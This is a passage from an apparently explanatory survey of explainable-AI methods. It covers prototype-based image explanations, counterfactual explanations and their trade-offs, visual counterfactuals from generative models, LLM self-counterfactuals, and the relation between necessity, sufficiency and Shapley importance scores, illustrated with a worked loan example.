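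Xu-Darme and colleagues measured this problem in trained networks, counting a patch as background if less than 5% of it overlapped with the bird. With the usual enlargement, 51.9% of the patches that ProtoTree matched in new photographs seemed to be background. With a method that traces the similarity back through the network to the pixels, the figure was 0.5%. A developer who trusted the usual display would have wrongly concluded that the network often recognized birds by the branches behind them.

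They also blacked out the pixels that each method ranked highest, up to 2% of the photograph. Blacking out the pixels chosen by the usual display left 95% of the similarity intact on average, compared with 98% for randomly chosen pixels and 65% for the tracing method. The usual display was therefore barely better than chance at finding the pixels the match depended on. ProtoPNet did better, perhaps because its test photographs were cropped to the bird, leaving less background to mark by mistake.

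Even when the box is in the right place, pixels outside it can affect how strongly the region inside matches a prototype. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) test for this by changing only the pixels outside the box and checking whether the similarity falls. In one of their examples, it fell by 75%. To reduce this effect, they show the network each training photograph twice, the second time with everything outside the matched region hidden, and penalize any difference between the two sets of similarities.

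Wolf and colleagues leave the network as it is and use Shapley values to measure each pixel's contribution to the distance to a prototype. On a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels first, their maps did more than 1,000 times better than ProtoPNet's. But the Shapley values depend on the choice of baseline.

### Colour, shape or texture

As with a heatmap, a match between two orange beaks doesn't show whether the network used their colour, shape or texture. To find out, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, alter one property of the image, such as its colour or shape, and record how much each prototype's similarity changes. This can show that a prototype depends on colour, but not which colour. LucidPPN, a later design that *OPAL* describes, separates colour from shape inside the network,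 but it needs another model to find the parts first.

Ma and colleagues show several patches for each prototype, so that users can look for what they share. ProtoConcepts, their design, represents a prototype as a ball in the latent space instead of a point. All patches inside the ball get the same similarity score, so any training patch in it can serve as a picture of the prototype. This is better than adding similar patches to the display of an ordinary ProtoPNet, because the network uses the grouping in its calculation. On one underlying network, accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 78.0% for ProtoPNet.

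Showing several patches for a prototype instead of one can correct a natural misreading. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet showed one patch with a red throat, the feature that birdwatchers use to tell the male from the female. The corresponding ProtoConcepts prototype had patches with both red and grey throats. The patches shared a grey head and the transition from head to body, so the red may not have mattered.

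To test whether people understood the explanations better, Ma and colleagues showed participants the network's explanations for its two most likely species in each of ten test photographs and asked which species the network had chosen. Participants were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts, which shows several patches per prototype, and 51.5% with ProtoPNet; guessing would give 50%. The difference was statistically significant, with about 50 participants per design. Still, participants were wrong more than a third of the time with ProtoConcepts, and ten photographs are a small sample of the network's decisions.

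### How people rate the prototypes

Davoodi and colleagues ran a broader test with paid online workers, on photographs of birds, cars, and cats and dogs. The workers judged whether a prototype marked a relevant part of its subject and whether the matched region in a new photograph showed the same thing as the prototype. In another task, they predicted the network's decision from its ten best-matching prototypes.

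| Design | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged similar | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | Not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

Most people could make sense of TesNet's and ProtoTree's prototypes on their own, but people rejected more than half of every design's matches, so better prototypes don't guarantee better comparisons. Sharing prototypes between species also has a drawback, since each prototype then counts towards several answers. ProtoPool's ten best prototypes were enough to reproduce only 12% of its decisions about birds.

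Newer designs have made the meaning of each prototype clearer. *Tell me why* (2025) builds prototypes on a large pretrained vision model. In its user study, on average 86% of a prototype's image samples fitted a single category, such as "breast". *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users split a mixed prototype in two by sorting its patches. It is harder to ensure that a new patch really shares the prototype's meaning.

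Participants correctly predicted ProtoPNet's decisions 96% of the time in Davoodi and colleagues' study but did no better than chance with the same design in Ma and colleagues' study, probably because the two studies showed them different information. Davoodi and colleagues listed the prototypes from strongest to weakest match, with a relative confidence and a class number for each. They also left out photographs where using only the ten best prototypes would have changed the network's answer. Their workers could often find the answer without looking at the photographs, by checking which class number appeared most often near the top, whereas Ma and colleagues' participants had to judge the resemblance themselves.

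## Counterfactuals: the smallest change that flips the decision

A counterfactual describes a case that the model would have decided differently, whereas heatmaps, similar examples and prototypes describe the decision it made. The refused applicant might learn that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been 56 instead of 40. This claim is easier to check than a conclusion drawn from a heatmap, since anyone with access to the model can enter the new income and see the result. How much the counterfactual explains depends on why the method picked this case from all those the model would approve.

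### Searching for the nearest case

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues keep the model's parameters fixed and adjust the input *x′* until this total is as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here *y′* is the score that the person wants, *d* is the distance from the original input *x*, and λ sets the size of the penalty for missing the target. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest the same kind of sum used to compare past applicants, with each feature's difference divided by that feature's spread. They measure the spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between the values in the data and the feature's median.

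The refused applicant needs a score of 0. With λ = 1, the total is smallest at an income of 46, where the score is −0.5 and the bank still refuses. The total is smallest at an income of 55 with λ = 10, and at 55.9 with λ = 100. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the score is close enough to the target. They also start each search from several random points, because a search through a neural network can end in different places. The different results can serve as a set of alternatives.

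In the bank's model, each feature can bring the score to 0 by itself:

| Change | New value | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income +16 | 56 | 16 / 20 = 0.8 |
| Years in job +4 | 5 | 4 / 3 = 1.33 |
| Debt −8 | 7 | 8 / 4 = 2 |

The nearest counterfactual raises only income, because income adds the most to the score for each unit of distance. Using a distance that adds up absolute differences tends to leave most features unchanged. If the bank squared the scaled differences before adding them, the nearest counterfactual would raise income by about 10.5, lower debt by 0.84 and add 0.95 years in the job, which is harder to explain to an applicant.

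The spreads matter just as much. If incomes typically varied by 10 instead of 20, the counterfactual with extra income would be at a distance of 1.6, and the nearest one would instead add four years in the job. The bank would then give the same applicant a different explanation, even though the model hadn't changed.

Wachter and colleagues studied a small network that predicts a student's first-year law school grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average result. When they measured distance without accounting for the features' different scales, one student's grade average went from 3.7 to an impossible −1.6, while the exam score fell from 48.0 to 45.9. After they scaled each feature by its spread, the counterfactual had a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1.

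### One true statement among many

If the search succeeds, the counterfactual is true of the model by construction, but so are many others. The refused applicant would also have got the loan with an income 8 higher and a debt 4 lower, or with any other changes that together add 0.8 to the score. A counterfactual about income therefore doesn't show that income was the reason for the refusal.

A counterfactual also doesn't show that the features it leaves unchanged are irrelevant. In the law-school network, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The same network made the predictions for white students, but their counterfactuals left race unchanged. Wachter and colleagues warn that an unchanged feature is not evidence that a decision was free of discrimination.

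The counterfactual also describes only the model. It holds every other feature constant, but a real applicant who changes jobs to earn more will also reset their years in the job.

### Six conditions and how they conflict

Since so many counterfactuals are true, researchers have proposed conditions for choosing among them. *ACE* (2025), which presents a method for finding counterfactuals, lists the usual ones:

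- Valid: the model does decide differently.
- Close: the total change is small.
- Sparse: few features change.
- Plausible: the new case fits the data and respects limits on the features.
- Actionable: only features that the person can change are different.
- Diverse: if there are several counterfactuals, they differ from one another.

Plausibility is the hardest to define, and *CF-OPT* (2024) notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) gives an example of an implausible counterfactual, in which a customer is told that they would have got credit with a negative income. The paper proposes a test that starts from the real case nearest to the counterfactual that the model correctly puts in the new class. The counterfactual is plausible if its distance from that case is about the same as the distance between that case and its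 nearest neighbour in the class.

The closest counterfactual may not be plausible. *CountARFactuals* (2024) points out that if all the regions with many real cases are far from the decision boundary, insisting on closeness produces unrealistic counterfactuals. For example, if nobody in the bank's data earns more than 50 during their first three years in a job, the nearest counterfactual, an income of 56 after one year, matches nobody in the data. The nearest one that fits the data has an income of 50 and 2.5 years in the job. It is farther away, at a distance of 1.0 instead of 0.8, and less sparse, because it changes two features instead of one.

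If the applicant can't wait another year and a half, the counterfactual also has to be actionable. The nearest actionable one has an income of 50 and a debt of 12, at a distance of 1.25.

The same conflicts appear in experiments. *DiCoFlex* (2025) compared several methods and found that none was best on every measure. Its own method produced counterfactuals that were more diverse and mostly more plausible than those of its rivals, but slightly less sparse. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) suggests that people could make the trade-offs themselves. This seems sensible for a loan, because the applicant knows better than the bank which changes are realistic.

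### Conditions that no method can meet together

Closeness and plausibility are matters of degree, so a method can give up some of one for the other. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, study stricter properties, which a method either has or lacks. Their example is a model that decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity:

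| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Beach | Beach | Beach |
| Mild | Mountain | Cinema | Cinema |
| Freezing | Cinema | Cinema | Mountain |

On a freezing day, the model chooses the cinema for a friend who likes reading. If the friend had liked skiing, it would have chosen the mountain. This ordinary counterfactual doesn't mean that skiers never go to the cinema, since the model chooses it for them on mild days. "If it had been hot" is a stronger counterfactual because the model never chooses the cinema on a hot day.

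Amgoud and Cooper distinguish five kinds of counterfactual, including sufficient and necessary reasons. Sufficient reasons give values that would lead to a different decision, while necessary reasons give values the decision depends on, so replacing them changes it.

| Kind | What it gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Values shared by every case with this decision | Beach: hot |
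| Local necessary | Values of this case that change the decision whatever replaces them | Mild, climbing: mild |
| Global sufficient | Values that never occur together with this decision | Mountain: freezing and climbing |
| Sceptical sufficient | The same, using only values that this case lacks | Mild, climbing: reading |
| Credulous sufficient | New values that change the decision in this case | Freezing, reading: skiing |

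They then prove that, for seven combinations of properties, no method can have all the properties in the combination for every model. One combination asks a method to explain every decision, to use only values that the case lacks, and to guarantee that those values lead to a different decision wherever they occur. This fails if, for example, a lender refuses everyone whose answers to two yes-or-no questions match. An applicant who answered "no" twice could get the loan by changing either answer. But a "yes" to one question doesn't guarantee the loan, because the lender also refuses people who answered "yes" to both.

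A method can't always use new values and also give the same explanation to everyone with the same decision. The applicants refused by the same lender have, between them, given every possible answer, so no answer is new to all of them.

Necessary reasons don't always exist either. On the freezing day with the reader, the model still chooses the cinema if only the activity changes to climbing, if only the temperature changes to mild, or if the temperature changes to mild and the activity to skiing. So no part of the case is sure to change the decision when replaced.

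Nearly all existing methods, including those that minimize a distance, produce credulous sufficient reasons. These exist for every decision, but they hold only for the case being explained. An income of 56 is enough for the refused applicant, but a person with the same income, a debt of 20 and 1 year in the job would score −0.5. The nine axioms don't include closeness, plausibility, actionability or diversity, which help to choose between counterfactuals of the same kind. Amgoud and Cooper note that requiring actionability may leave none to choose from.

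### Tiny changes to pixels

Minimizing the distance works much less well for photographs, because the smallest change that flips a network's decision can be one that people hardly see. Researchers call an image changed in this way an adversarial example and usually study it as an attack. Wachter and colleagues call the smallest such change "a counterfactual by a different name", because searching for it means solving the same problem as their formula.

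Small changes can have a large effect because a photograph contains so many numbers. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000. Suppose a network's score were a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights of about 0.001 in magnitude. Changing each number by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, would be too small a difference to notice in any one pixel, but if every change were in the direction that raises the score, the score would rise by about 1.5.

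The result is valid and extremely close to the original. If such a change switched the network's answer from "auklet" to "cormorant", it would be a true counterfactual. But the two photographs would look the same, so the user wouldn't learn whether the beak, the crest or any other nameable feature had mattered. Wachter and colleagues suggest that these images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and conclude that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to be possible as to be close.

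### Counterfactual images from generative models

To keep the images realistic, researchers use generative models, which learn to produce images like those in their training data. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, describe an example called Revise. An encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers, *z*, and a decoder *G* turns such a list back into an image. Revise changes *z* in small steps to reduce

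loss(f(G(z)), target class) + λ × ‖G(z) − x‖₁

where the last term adds up the differences between the pixels of the new image and the original. Since the decoder has learned to draw digits, for example, the result tends to look like a digit. The method does not always find a counterfactual, and an earlier test on handwritten digits reported failures for 22% of the images.

Newer methods mostly use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. According to *FiRe* (2026), DiME was the first to use them for counterfactuals. DiME adds noise to the photograph and then removes it gradually, using the classifier's gradient at each step to steer the image towards the target class. Another approach starts with an adversarial change and uses the diffusion model to make it more meaningful.

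A realistic image can still flip the network's decision for a meaningless reason. To test for this, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, 2025) trained a second network to imitate the classifier, starting from different random parameters. If a counterfactual depends on chance details of the first network's parameters, it probably won't flip the second network's decision.

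For a network that recognized smiles, 91% of DiME's successful counterfactuals also flipped the copy. Bender and colleagues then added a small copyright tag to the corner of the photographs, so that the tag often appeared with one of the two answers, and trained the network on these photographs. After this training, 12% of DiME's counterfactuals flipped the copy, compared with 15% for a faster version of DiME and 56% for a third method.

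Bender and colleagues' own method searches on an imitation of the classifier that smooths out small irregularities in its output. All of its successful counterfactuals for the tagged photographs flipped the copy's decision. The test probably favours this method, since both rely on networks trained to imitate the original, but the other methods' low figures are still a reason to check realistic counterfactuals for accidental flips.

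The smallest change may not be the right goal. If a network's score for "smiling" is close to the threshold, faint changes to unrelated pixels may be enough to flip the decision. A clear change to the mouth alters the image more but is easier to understand. For a classifier of blond hair, one method found that either darker hair or an added beard could flip the decision. A user who saw only the darker hair would have thought the network was working as intended and missed the effect of the beard.

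### Changes that the viewer misses

A generator may also change more of the picture than the viewer notices. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph of a jay that an earlier method altered until the classifier labelled it a bulbul, another kind of bird. The method changed the bird's head and feathers, but also the texture of the branch and the copyright caption. Any of these changes could have flipped the decision. Sobieski and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, since viewers who expect the head to matter may look only at the head.

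They solve this by letting the generator repaint only one region and keep every other pixel. Repainting only the head or only the body was enough to change the model's decision from jay to bulbul. The user can draw the region by hand, or the program can choose it by adding up Integrated Gradients scores within squares of the image and keeping the squares with the highest totals. As with a heatmap, the user knows where the decisive change is, but not whether it was the colour or the shape.

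*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets users switch named concepts on or off, while a mask limits the changes to the most relevant parts of the image. The user can then name the change, but still has to check that nothing else changed with it.

### What people draw

Delaney and colleagues compared counterfactuals from four methods with ones that people made. They trained a network to read handwritten digits and picked 50 of the 107 test images that it misread, such as a 5 that it read as a 3. 42 computer science students used a simple drawing program to edit each image to help the network label it correctly. The researchers told half of the students to make the smallest possible changes.

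The students made larger edits than three of the four methods, including the one that uses Wachter and colleagues' formula. Students told to change as little as possible edited less, but still more than these three methods. The fourth method, Revise, made larger edits than the students when measured by the sum of the pixel differences, but the sizes were not reliably different when measured by straight-line distance.

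The students' images were also closer to prototypes of the correct class than the images from any of the four methods, measured by the cosine of gradients. In a pilot with five people and 30 quick sketches, the network had mistaken one sketch of a helicopter for a mushroom. People added rotor blades, while the methods that produced an answer made almost invisible changes to a few pixels.

This is good evidence that people don't naturally explain a mistake by making the smallest change that corrects it, but weaker evidence about which counterfactuals help them. People were asked to help the network, and since they couldn't see its decision boundary, they had good reason to go well past it. A clear 5 also shows what a 5 looks like, but not how small a change would have been enough for this network. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) reports that, in an abstract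 setting, people learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones.

### Language models that state their own counterfactuals

A user can ask a language model what would have changed its answer. The model then writes a counterfactual without running a search, so nothing guarantees that it is valid.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on several small tasks. In one, the model decided whether a person earned more than $50,000, given their age and education. The others concerned house prices and heart disease. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could get the model's answer to every one and find the true nearest counterfactual.

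When asked for a counterfactual with no mention of its size, the models nearly always gave a valid one, but it usually changed the input far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid counterfactual every time, but on house prices it overshot the boundary by an average of 42% of the data's full range. When it had to describe a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest one possible in 46% of cases, with 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms, 4 floors and 10,000 square feet. This shows that o3 predicts higher prices for large houses, but shows very little about where its decision changes.

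When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little to flip the decision. On the income task, the share of valid counterfactuals fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found the exact nearest counterfactual in 14.9% of cases, up from 2.9% without that request.

The models more likely failed because they didn't try to predict their own answers than because their answers were unstable or their arithmetic was poor. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for one model, and 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failures either, at least for the models trained to reason at length, which compared distances correctly in at least 98% of trials. In 30 samples of its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B treated the decision as some other system's. Instructing it to predict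 its own answers raised its share of valid counterfactuals on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

Larger models are better at writing counterfactuals for their own decisions about text. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten open models classify film reviews as positive or negative and then edit each review to reverse their own answer. In the Llama 3 family, the share of edits that worked rose from 4% for the smallest model to 89% for the largest. But this doesn't require much self-knowledge, because replacing "dull" with "engaging" will reverse the answer of almost any review classifier, including the model that made the edit.

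Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to list the decisive words before editing. This brought the edits closer to the words that human annotators had marked, but didn't consistently make them work better. With the largest Qwen 2.5 model, the explanations for film reviews looked more sensible to people but described the model less well: the match with the annotators' words rose from 54% to 60%, while the share of successful edits fell from 94% to 83%.

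Training can reduce the trade-off between valid and small changes. *Macro* (2026) trained models to prefer better counterfactuals over worse ones, which raised validity by 12.55% on average and made the changes slightly smaller.

Users can test a stated counterfactual by giving it to the model as a new question. They should do this in a fresh conversation, because *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that leaving the earlier exchange in view strongly affects the new answer. They can also try values in between to check whether the stated change is larger than necessary. Suppose a model says that a house would have needed 10,000 square feet instead of 500. If its answer switches only once between those sizes, five questions that each halve the remaining range can locate the switch to within 500 square feet.

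## Why the most important feature may not be the one that flips the decision

The refused applicant's largest importance score is for time in the job, but their nearest counterfactual changes income. Both explanations are correct, because the feature with the largest score isn't necessarily the one that would have to change for the bank to approve the loan.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A feature's value is necessary for a decision if the decision would change without it. It is sufficient if it secures that decision whatever the other features are. (Amgoud and Cooper's "sufficient reasons" are different, because they are sufficient for some other decision.)

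To ask what the model would have decided without a feature, we have to choose a value to replace it. If we use the average applicant's values, this applicant's single year in the job was necessary for the refusal, because with the average of 5 years their score would have been exactly 0 and the bank would have approved the loan. Neither their income nor their debt was necessary, since replacing either one with the average still gives a score of −0.3. No single value was sufficient for the refusal. For example, someone with 1 year in the job who is otherwise average scores 0.2 and gets the loan.

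Few features of a complex model are strictly necessary or sufficient, so Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, define degrees of each:

- Necessity: Pr(changing this value would change the decision | the feature has this value and the model made this decision)
- Sufficiency: Pr(the model makes this decision | the feature is fixed at this value)

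A feature's necessity and sufficiency can be estimated by restricting what a search for counterfactuals may change. For necessity, the search may change only that feature, and the score is the share of attempts that flip the decision. For sufficiency, the search may change everything except that feature, and the score is how far the success rate falls compared with an unrestricted search. If the unrestricted search always succeeds and the restricted one succeeds 80% of the time, the feature's sufficiency is 0.2.

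### Two models with the same scores

Suppose a case has both features, *a* and *b*. One model outputs 1 if at least one of them is present, and another outputs 1 only if both are. The baseline is a case with neither.

| | *a* or *b* | *a* and *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from adding *a* first | 1 | 0 |
| Gain from adding *a* second | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of *a* | ½ | ½ |
| Output after removing only *a* | 1 | 0 |

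The numbers for *b* are the same. Each feature is sufficient but not necessary in the "or" model, and necessary but not sufficient in the "and" model. The scores are ½ and ½ in both models, so they don't show whether removing one feature would flip the decision.

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) shows why the Shapley value loses this information. For a yes-or-no decision, *v(S)* in Shapley's formula is the probability that the features in *S* are sufficient for the decision. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average amount it adds to that probability when it joins a set. In the "or" model, *a* contributes everything when it is added first and nothing when it is added second. In the "and" model the reverse is true, but the average is the same.

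A feature with a score of zero can also flip a decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, construct a model with three features that outputs 1 only when *a* is present alone, *b* is present alone, or all three are present. When all three are present, removing any one of them changes the output to 0. Yet the Shapley values are ½ for *a*, ½ for *b* and 0 for *c*. Adding *c* to *a* or *b* alone changes the output from 1 to 0, and adding it to both together changes the output from 0 to 1, so its effects cancel out in the average.

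### Distance from the average, distance to the boundary

The bank's model has no such interactions. The disagreement about the refused loan arises because the two methods use different distances. An importance score multiplies the feature's weight by the applicant's distance from the average, while the nearest counterfactual depends on the applicant's distance from the decision boundary, measured in typical spreads of each feature.

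| | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant minus average | −10 | +5 | −4 |
| Importance score | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Effect of one typical spread on the model's score | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Spreads needed to gain 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.33 |

Time in the job has the largest importance score because this applicant has held their job for an unusually short time. Income gives the nearest counterfactual because incomes vary so much that a rise of 16 thousand counts as a small change.

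Changing a feature by one typical spread has the same effect on every applicant's score, so the nearest counterfactual raises income for everyone the bank refuses. An applicant with an income of 60, a debt of 25 and 1 year in the job also scores −0.8. Their income is above average and has an importance score of +0.5, while their debt has −1.5. Their nearest counterfactual is still an extra 16 thousand in income, but they would be wrong to conclude that the bank refused them for earning too little.

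The two explanations agree if they use the same comparison. In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Dervovic and Long (2021) propose using counterfactuals as the SHAP baseline instead of the whole population. The refused applicant's nearest counterfactual has an income of 56 and the same debt and time in the job. With that baseline, income gets a SHAP value of 0.05 × (40 − 56) = −0.8 and the other features get 0.

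### The case against explaining decisions with scores

Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that importance scores are poorly suited to explaining decisions, even if they describe predictions well. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A decision is different from a prediction. A lender may predict the risk of default, weigh it against the interest rate and then apply a threshold.
2. Importance scores usually divide up the prediction, and a feature can have a large effect on the prediction without affecting the decision.
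3. Computing the scores for the decision itself solves that problem, but each feature still gets a single number, averaged over many combinations of the others.
4. Decision rules that respond differently to the same change can have identical averages.
5. To explain a decision is to identify the inputs that caused it, meaning the sets of features whose replacement would have changed it.
6. Importance scores therefore don't explain decisions, and such sets do.

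They illustrate the gap between predictions and decisions with the formula *a* + *b* + 10*ac* + 10*bc*, where the decision is positive if the total is at least 1. When all three features are present, the total is 22 and the Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10. Feature *c* has the largest score but never affects the decision, because the total is already high enough if *a* or *b* is present, and *c* adds nothing if neither is.

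The problem with averages also appeared in real data. Researchers trained a model on loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, and simulated a system that refuses anyone whose estimated probability of default is above 23%. For one refused applicant, they let only the loan amount and income vary. Replacing either with the average was enough for approval, and SHAP gave each a score of 0.5. When they lowered the threshold by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but the scores were still 0.5 each.

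Their alternative is to list every set of features that flips the decision when average values replace the actual ones, leaving out any set that would still work with fewer features. For the bank's applicant, the list has two entries, which are time in the job by itself and income together with debt. Both the list and the importance scores put time in the job first, because both compare the applicant with the average. Unlike the scores, the list shows which changes flip the decision alone and which do so only in combination.

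Such lists can be long. Loan amount had the largest score for four refused Lending Club applicants, but one of them had 6 sets and another had 15, and they shared only one. The lists also depend on the replacement values, just as scores depend on the baseline. The applicant with 6 sets had asked for $16,122 more than average, and that was enough to explain the refusal. But the amount was only $123 more than a regression fitted to approved applicants predicted from the applicant's other features. With the regression's predictions as replacements, the only remaining explanation was that the applicant's income was $32,568 lower than predicted.

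The fifth step is the most open to dispute. It is reasonable for an applicant who wants to know what would have got them the loan. But a risk analyst may want to know how much each feature added to the estimated probability of default, and the scores are more useful for that.

### What a flip leaves out

Defenders of importance scores usually reply that a counterfactual lists the features that changed but doesn't show how much each change contributed. Meulemeester, Mazzine Barbosa De Oliveira and Martens (2023), in *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, accept this criticism and apply Shapley's rule to the changes, starting from the person's actual case. In their example, a credit card applicant would have succeeded if they had been 28 instead of 20 and had earned $4,000 instead of $1,200. Together the changes raise the model's score from 0.2 to 0.95, past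 a threshold of 0.5. Salary accounts for 53.3% of the rise and age for 46.7%.

These percentages measure how much each feature contributes to the change in score, not whether that contribution is needed to flip the decision. Suppose the refused loan applicant sees the counterfactual with an income of 50 and 2.5 years in the job. Income contributes 0.5 of the 0.8 points they need, or 62.5%, and time in the job contributes the other 37.5%. But either change alone would leave them below the threshold, so both are equally necessary.

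Another way to get degrees of importance is to generate many counterfactuals and count how often each feature changes. Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, show how this can mislead. Their model accepts a case if the first feature is present together with either the second or both the third and fourth. A counterfactual removes all four and a fifth feature that the model ignores. Counting changes gives each of the five a share of ⅕. Shapley values for the decision, with this counterfactual as the baseline, are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 0.

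Albini and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same result if every counterfactual contains only necessary changes, so that undoing any of them restores the original decision. But under that condition, all the changes within one counterfactual get equal shares, so a ranking can come only from averaging over several counterfactuals. Their experiments suggest that ordinary counterfactuals often fall far short of this condition. On three datasets about credit and income, they ranked features by counting changes, before and after removing the unnecessary ones. The rank correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.03 to 0.77.

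### How often the two kinds disagree

Mothilal and colleagues measured the disagreement on two loan datasets and one income dataset, using 200 test cases from each. They took the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest and tried to flip the decision by changing one at a time. They searched for counterfactuals with Wachter and colleagues' method and with DiCE, which looks for several at once and favors ones that differ from each other.

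On a German credit dataset with 20 features, none of the top three had a necessity above 50%, and it was often below 30%. Changing the other 17 features flipped the decision almost every time, but that comparison favours them because it changes 17 features rather than one. The sufficiency results don't have this problem. On the German credit and income data, holding a top feature fixed hardly reduced how often the search found a counterfactual, so its sufficiency was close to zero.

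Features ranked higher by their scores were still generally more necessary, with one exception in LIME's ranking for the income data. On the Lending Club data, the model relied mostly on the lender's own grade for each loan. LIME ranked the grade first in 98% of cases, and changing LIME's top feature was nearly always enough to produce one counterfactual.

When Mothilal and colleagues ranked features by how often they changed in counterfactuals, the results again differed from the importance scores. On the German credit data, the correlation between DiCE's ranking and those of LIME and SHAP was below 0.25, and it could turn negative as DiCE produced more counterfactuals per case. The two features that DiCE changed most often were 13th and 18th in LIME's ranking. Part of this gap arises because DiCE generates varied counterfactuals, so it tends to change features that its other counterfactuals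 haven't changed. The ranking from Wachter and colleagues' method was closer to the importance scores.

Methods of the same kind also disagree. For a model that uses 222 features to predict whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital, LIME's and SHAP's scores were almost uncorrelated. Changing the feature that LIME ranked third produced nearly twice as many counterfactuals as changing the one it ranked first or second. In about a quarter of cases, this third feature was the triage nurse's rating of how severe the patient's condition was.

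When a case lies close to the threshold, a feature can also be necessary to the decision while contributing very little to the score. Fernández-Loría and colleagues simulated an advertiser that uses people's Facebook likes to find users over 50. One 34-year-old had an estimated probability of 42%, just above the cut-off of 41.1%. Removing any one of at least five likes, including Paul McCartney and Elvis Presley, would have stopped the advert. SHAP's top three likes also varied over five runs, with only McCartney appearing every time, because the method had to sample from the possible combinations of the user's 64 likes.

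### Balancing necessity and sufficiency

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) combines the two properties in one measure. For a set of features *S*, let *f_S* be the model's average output when only the features in *S* keep their actual values and the rest come from the baseline. The measure adds two gaps:

α × |f(x) − f_S| + (1 − α) × |f_rest − f_baseline|

The first gap is small if *S* is sufficient to reproduce the output. The second is small if *S* is necessary, in the strict sense that the output returns to the baseline without it. The method looks for the set, up to a chosen size, with the smallest total gap, and α sets how much each gap counts toward that total.

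In the "or" model, the set containing only *a* has a sufficiency gap of 0 and a necessity gap of 1, for a total of 1 − α. In the "and" model, the gaps are reversed and the total is α. When the two gaps are weighted equally (α = ½), both totals are ½, so the measure fails to distinguish the models, just as the Shapley values did. Users can avoid this by trying several values of α or by looking at the two gaps separately. The set containing both *a* and *b* has a total of 0 in either model, because together they are necessary and sufficient.

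### Adjusting a similar example step by step

Another way to combine the two kinds of explanation is to start from a real case and change it into the one being explained. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adapts this from property valuation, where appraisers take the price of a similar house and adjust it for each difference. The method makes the adjustments one after another, basing each on the AI model's predictions. It learns a path that stays close to the model's output, changes few features at each step and avoids changing the same feature repeatedly.

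One of their examples values a house by starting from a similar one that sold for $600,000:

| Change to the similar house | Effect | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|
| Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

A second house, adjusted in the same way, came to $662,300. The average of the two, weighted by similarity, was $620,200.

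The steps give a user something specific to question, such as why moving 0.05 miles closer to downtown should add $44,800. But they only approximate the model. The model's predictions for the first house and the one in question differ by $49,800, while the steps add up to $29,300.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with 330 online participants, who estimated house prices or salaries by giving a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value. Participants who saw step-by-step adjustments made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than those who saw unadjusted examples, examples with a regression formula, or examples adjusted in a single step. Two examples worked better than one, but errors rose when the number of examples went from three to four. Participants' ratings of helpfulness and ease of use didn't differ significantly between the methods.

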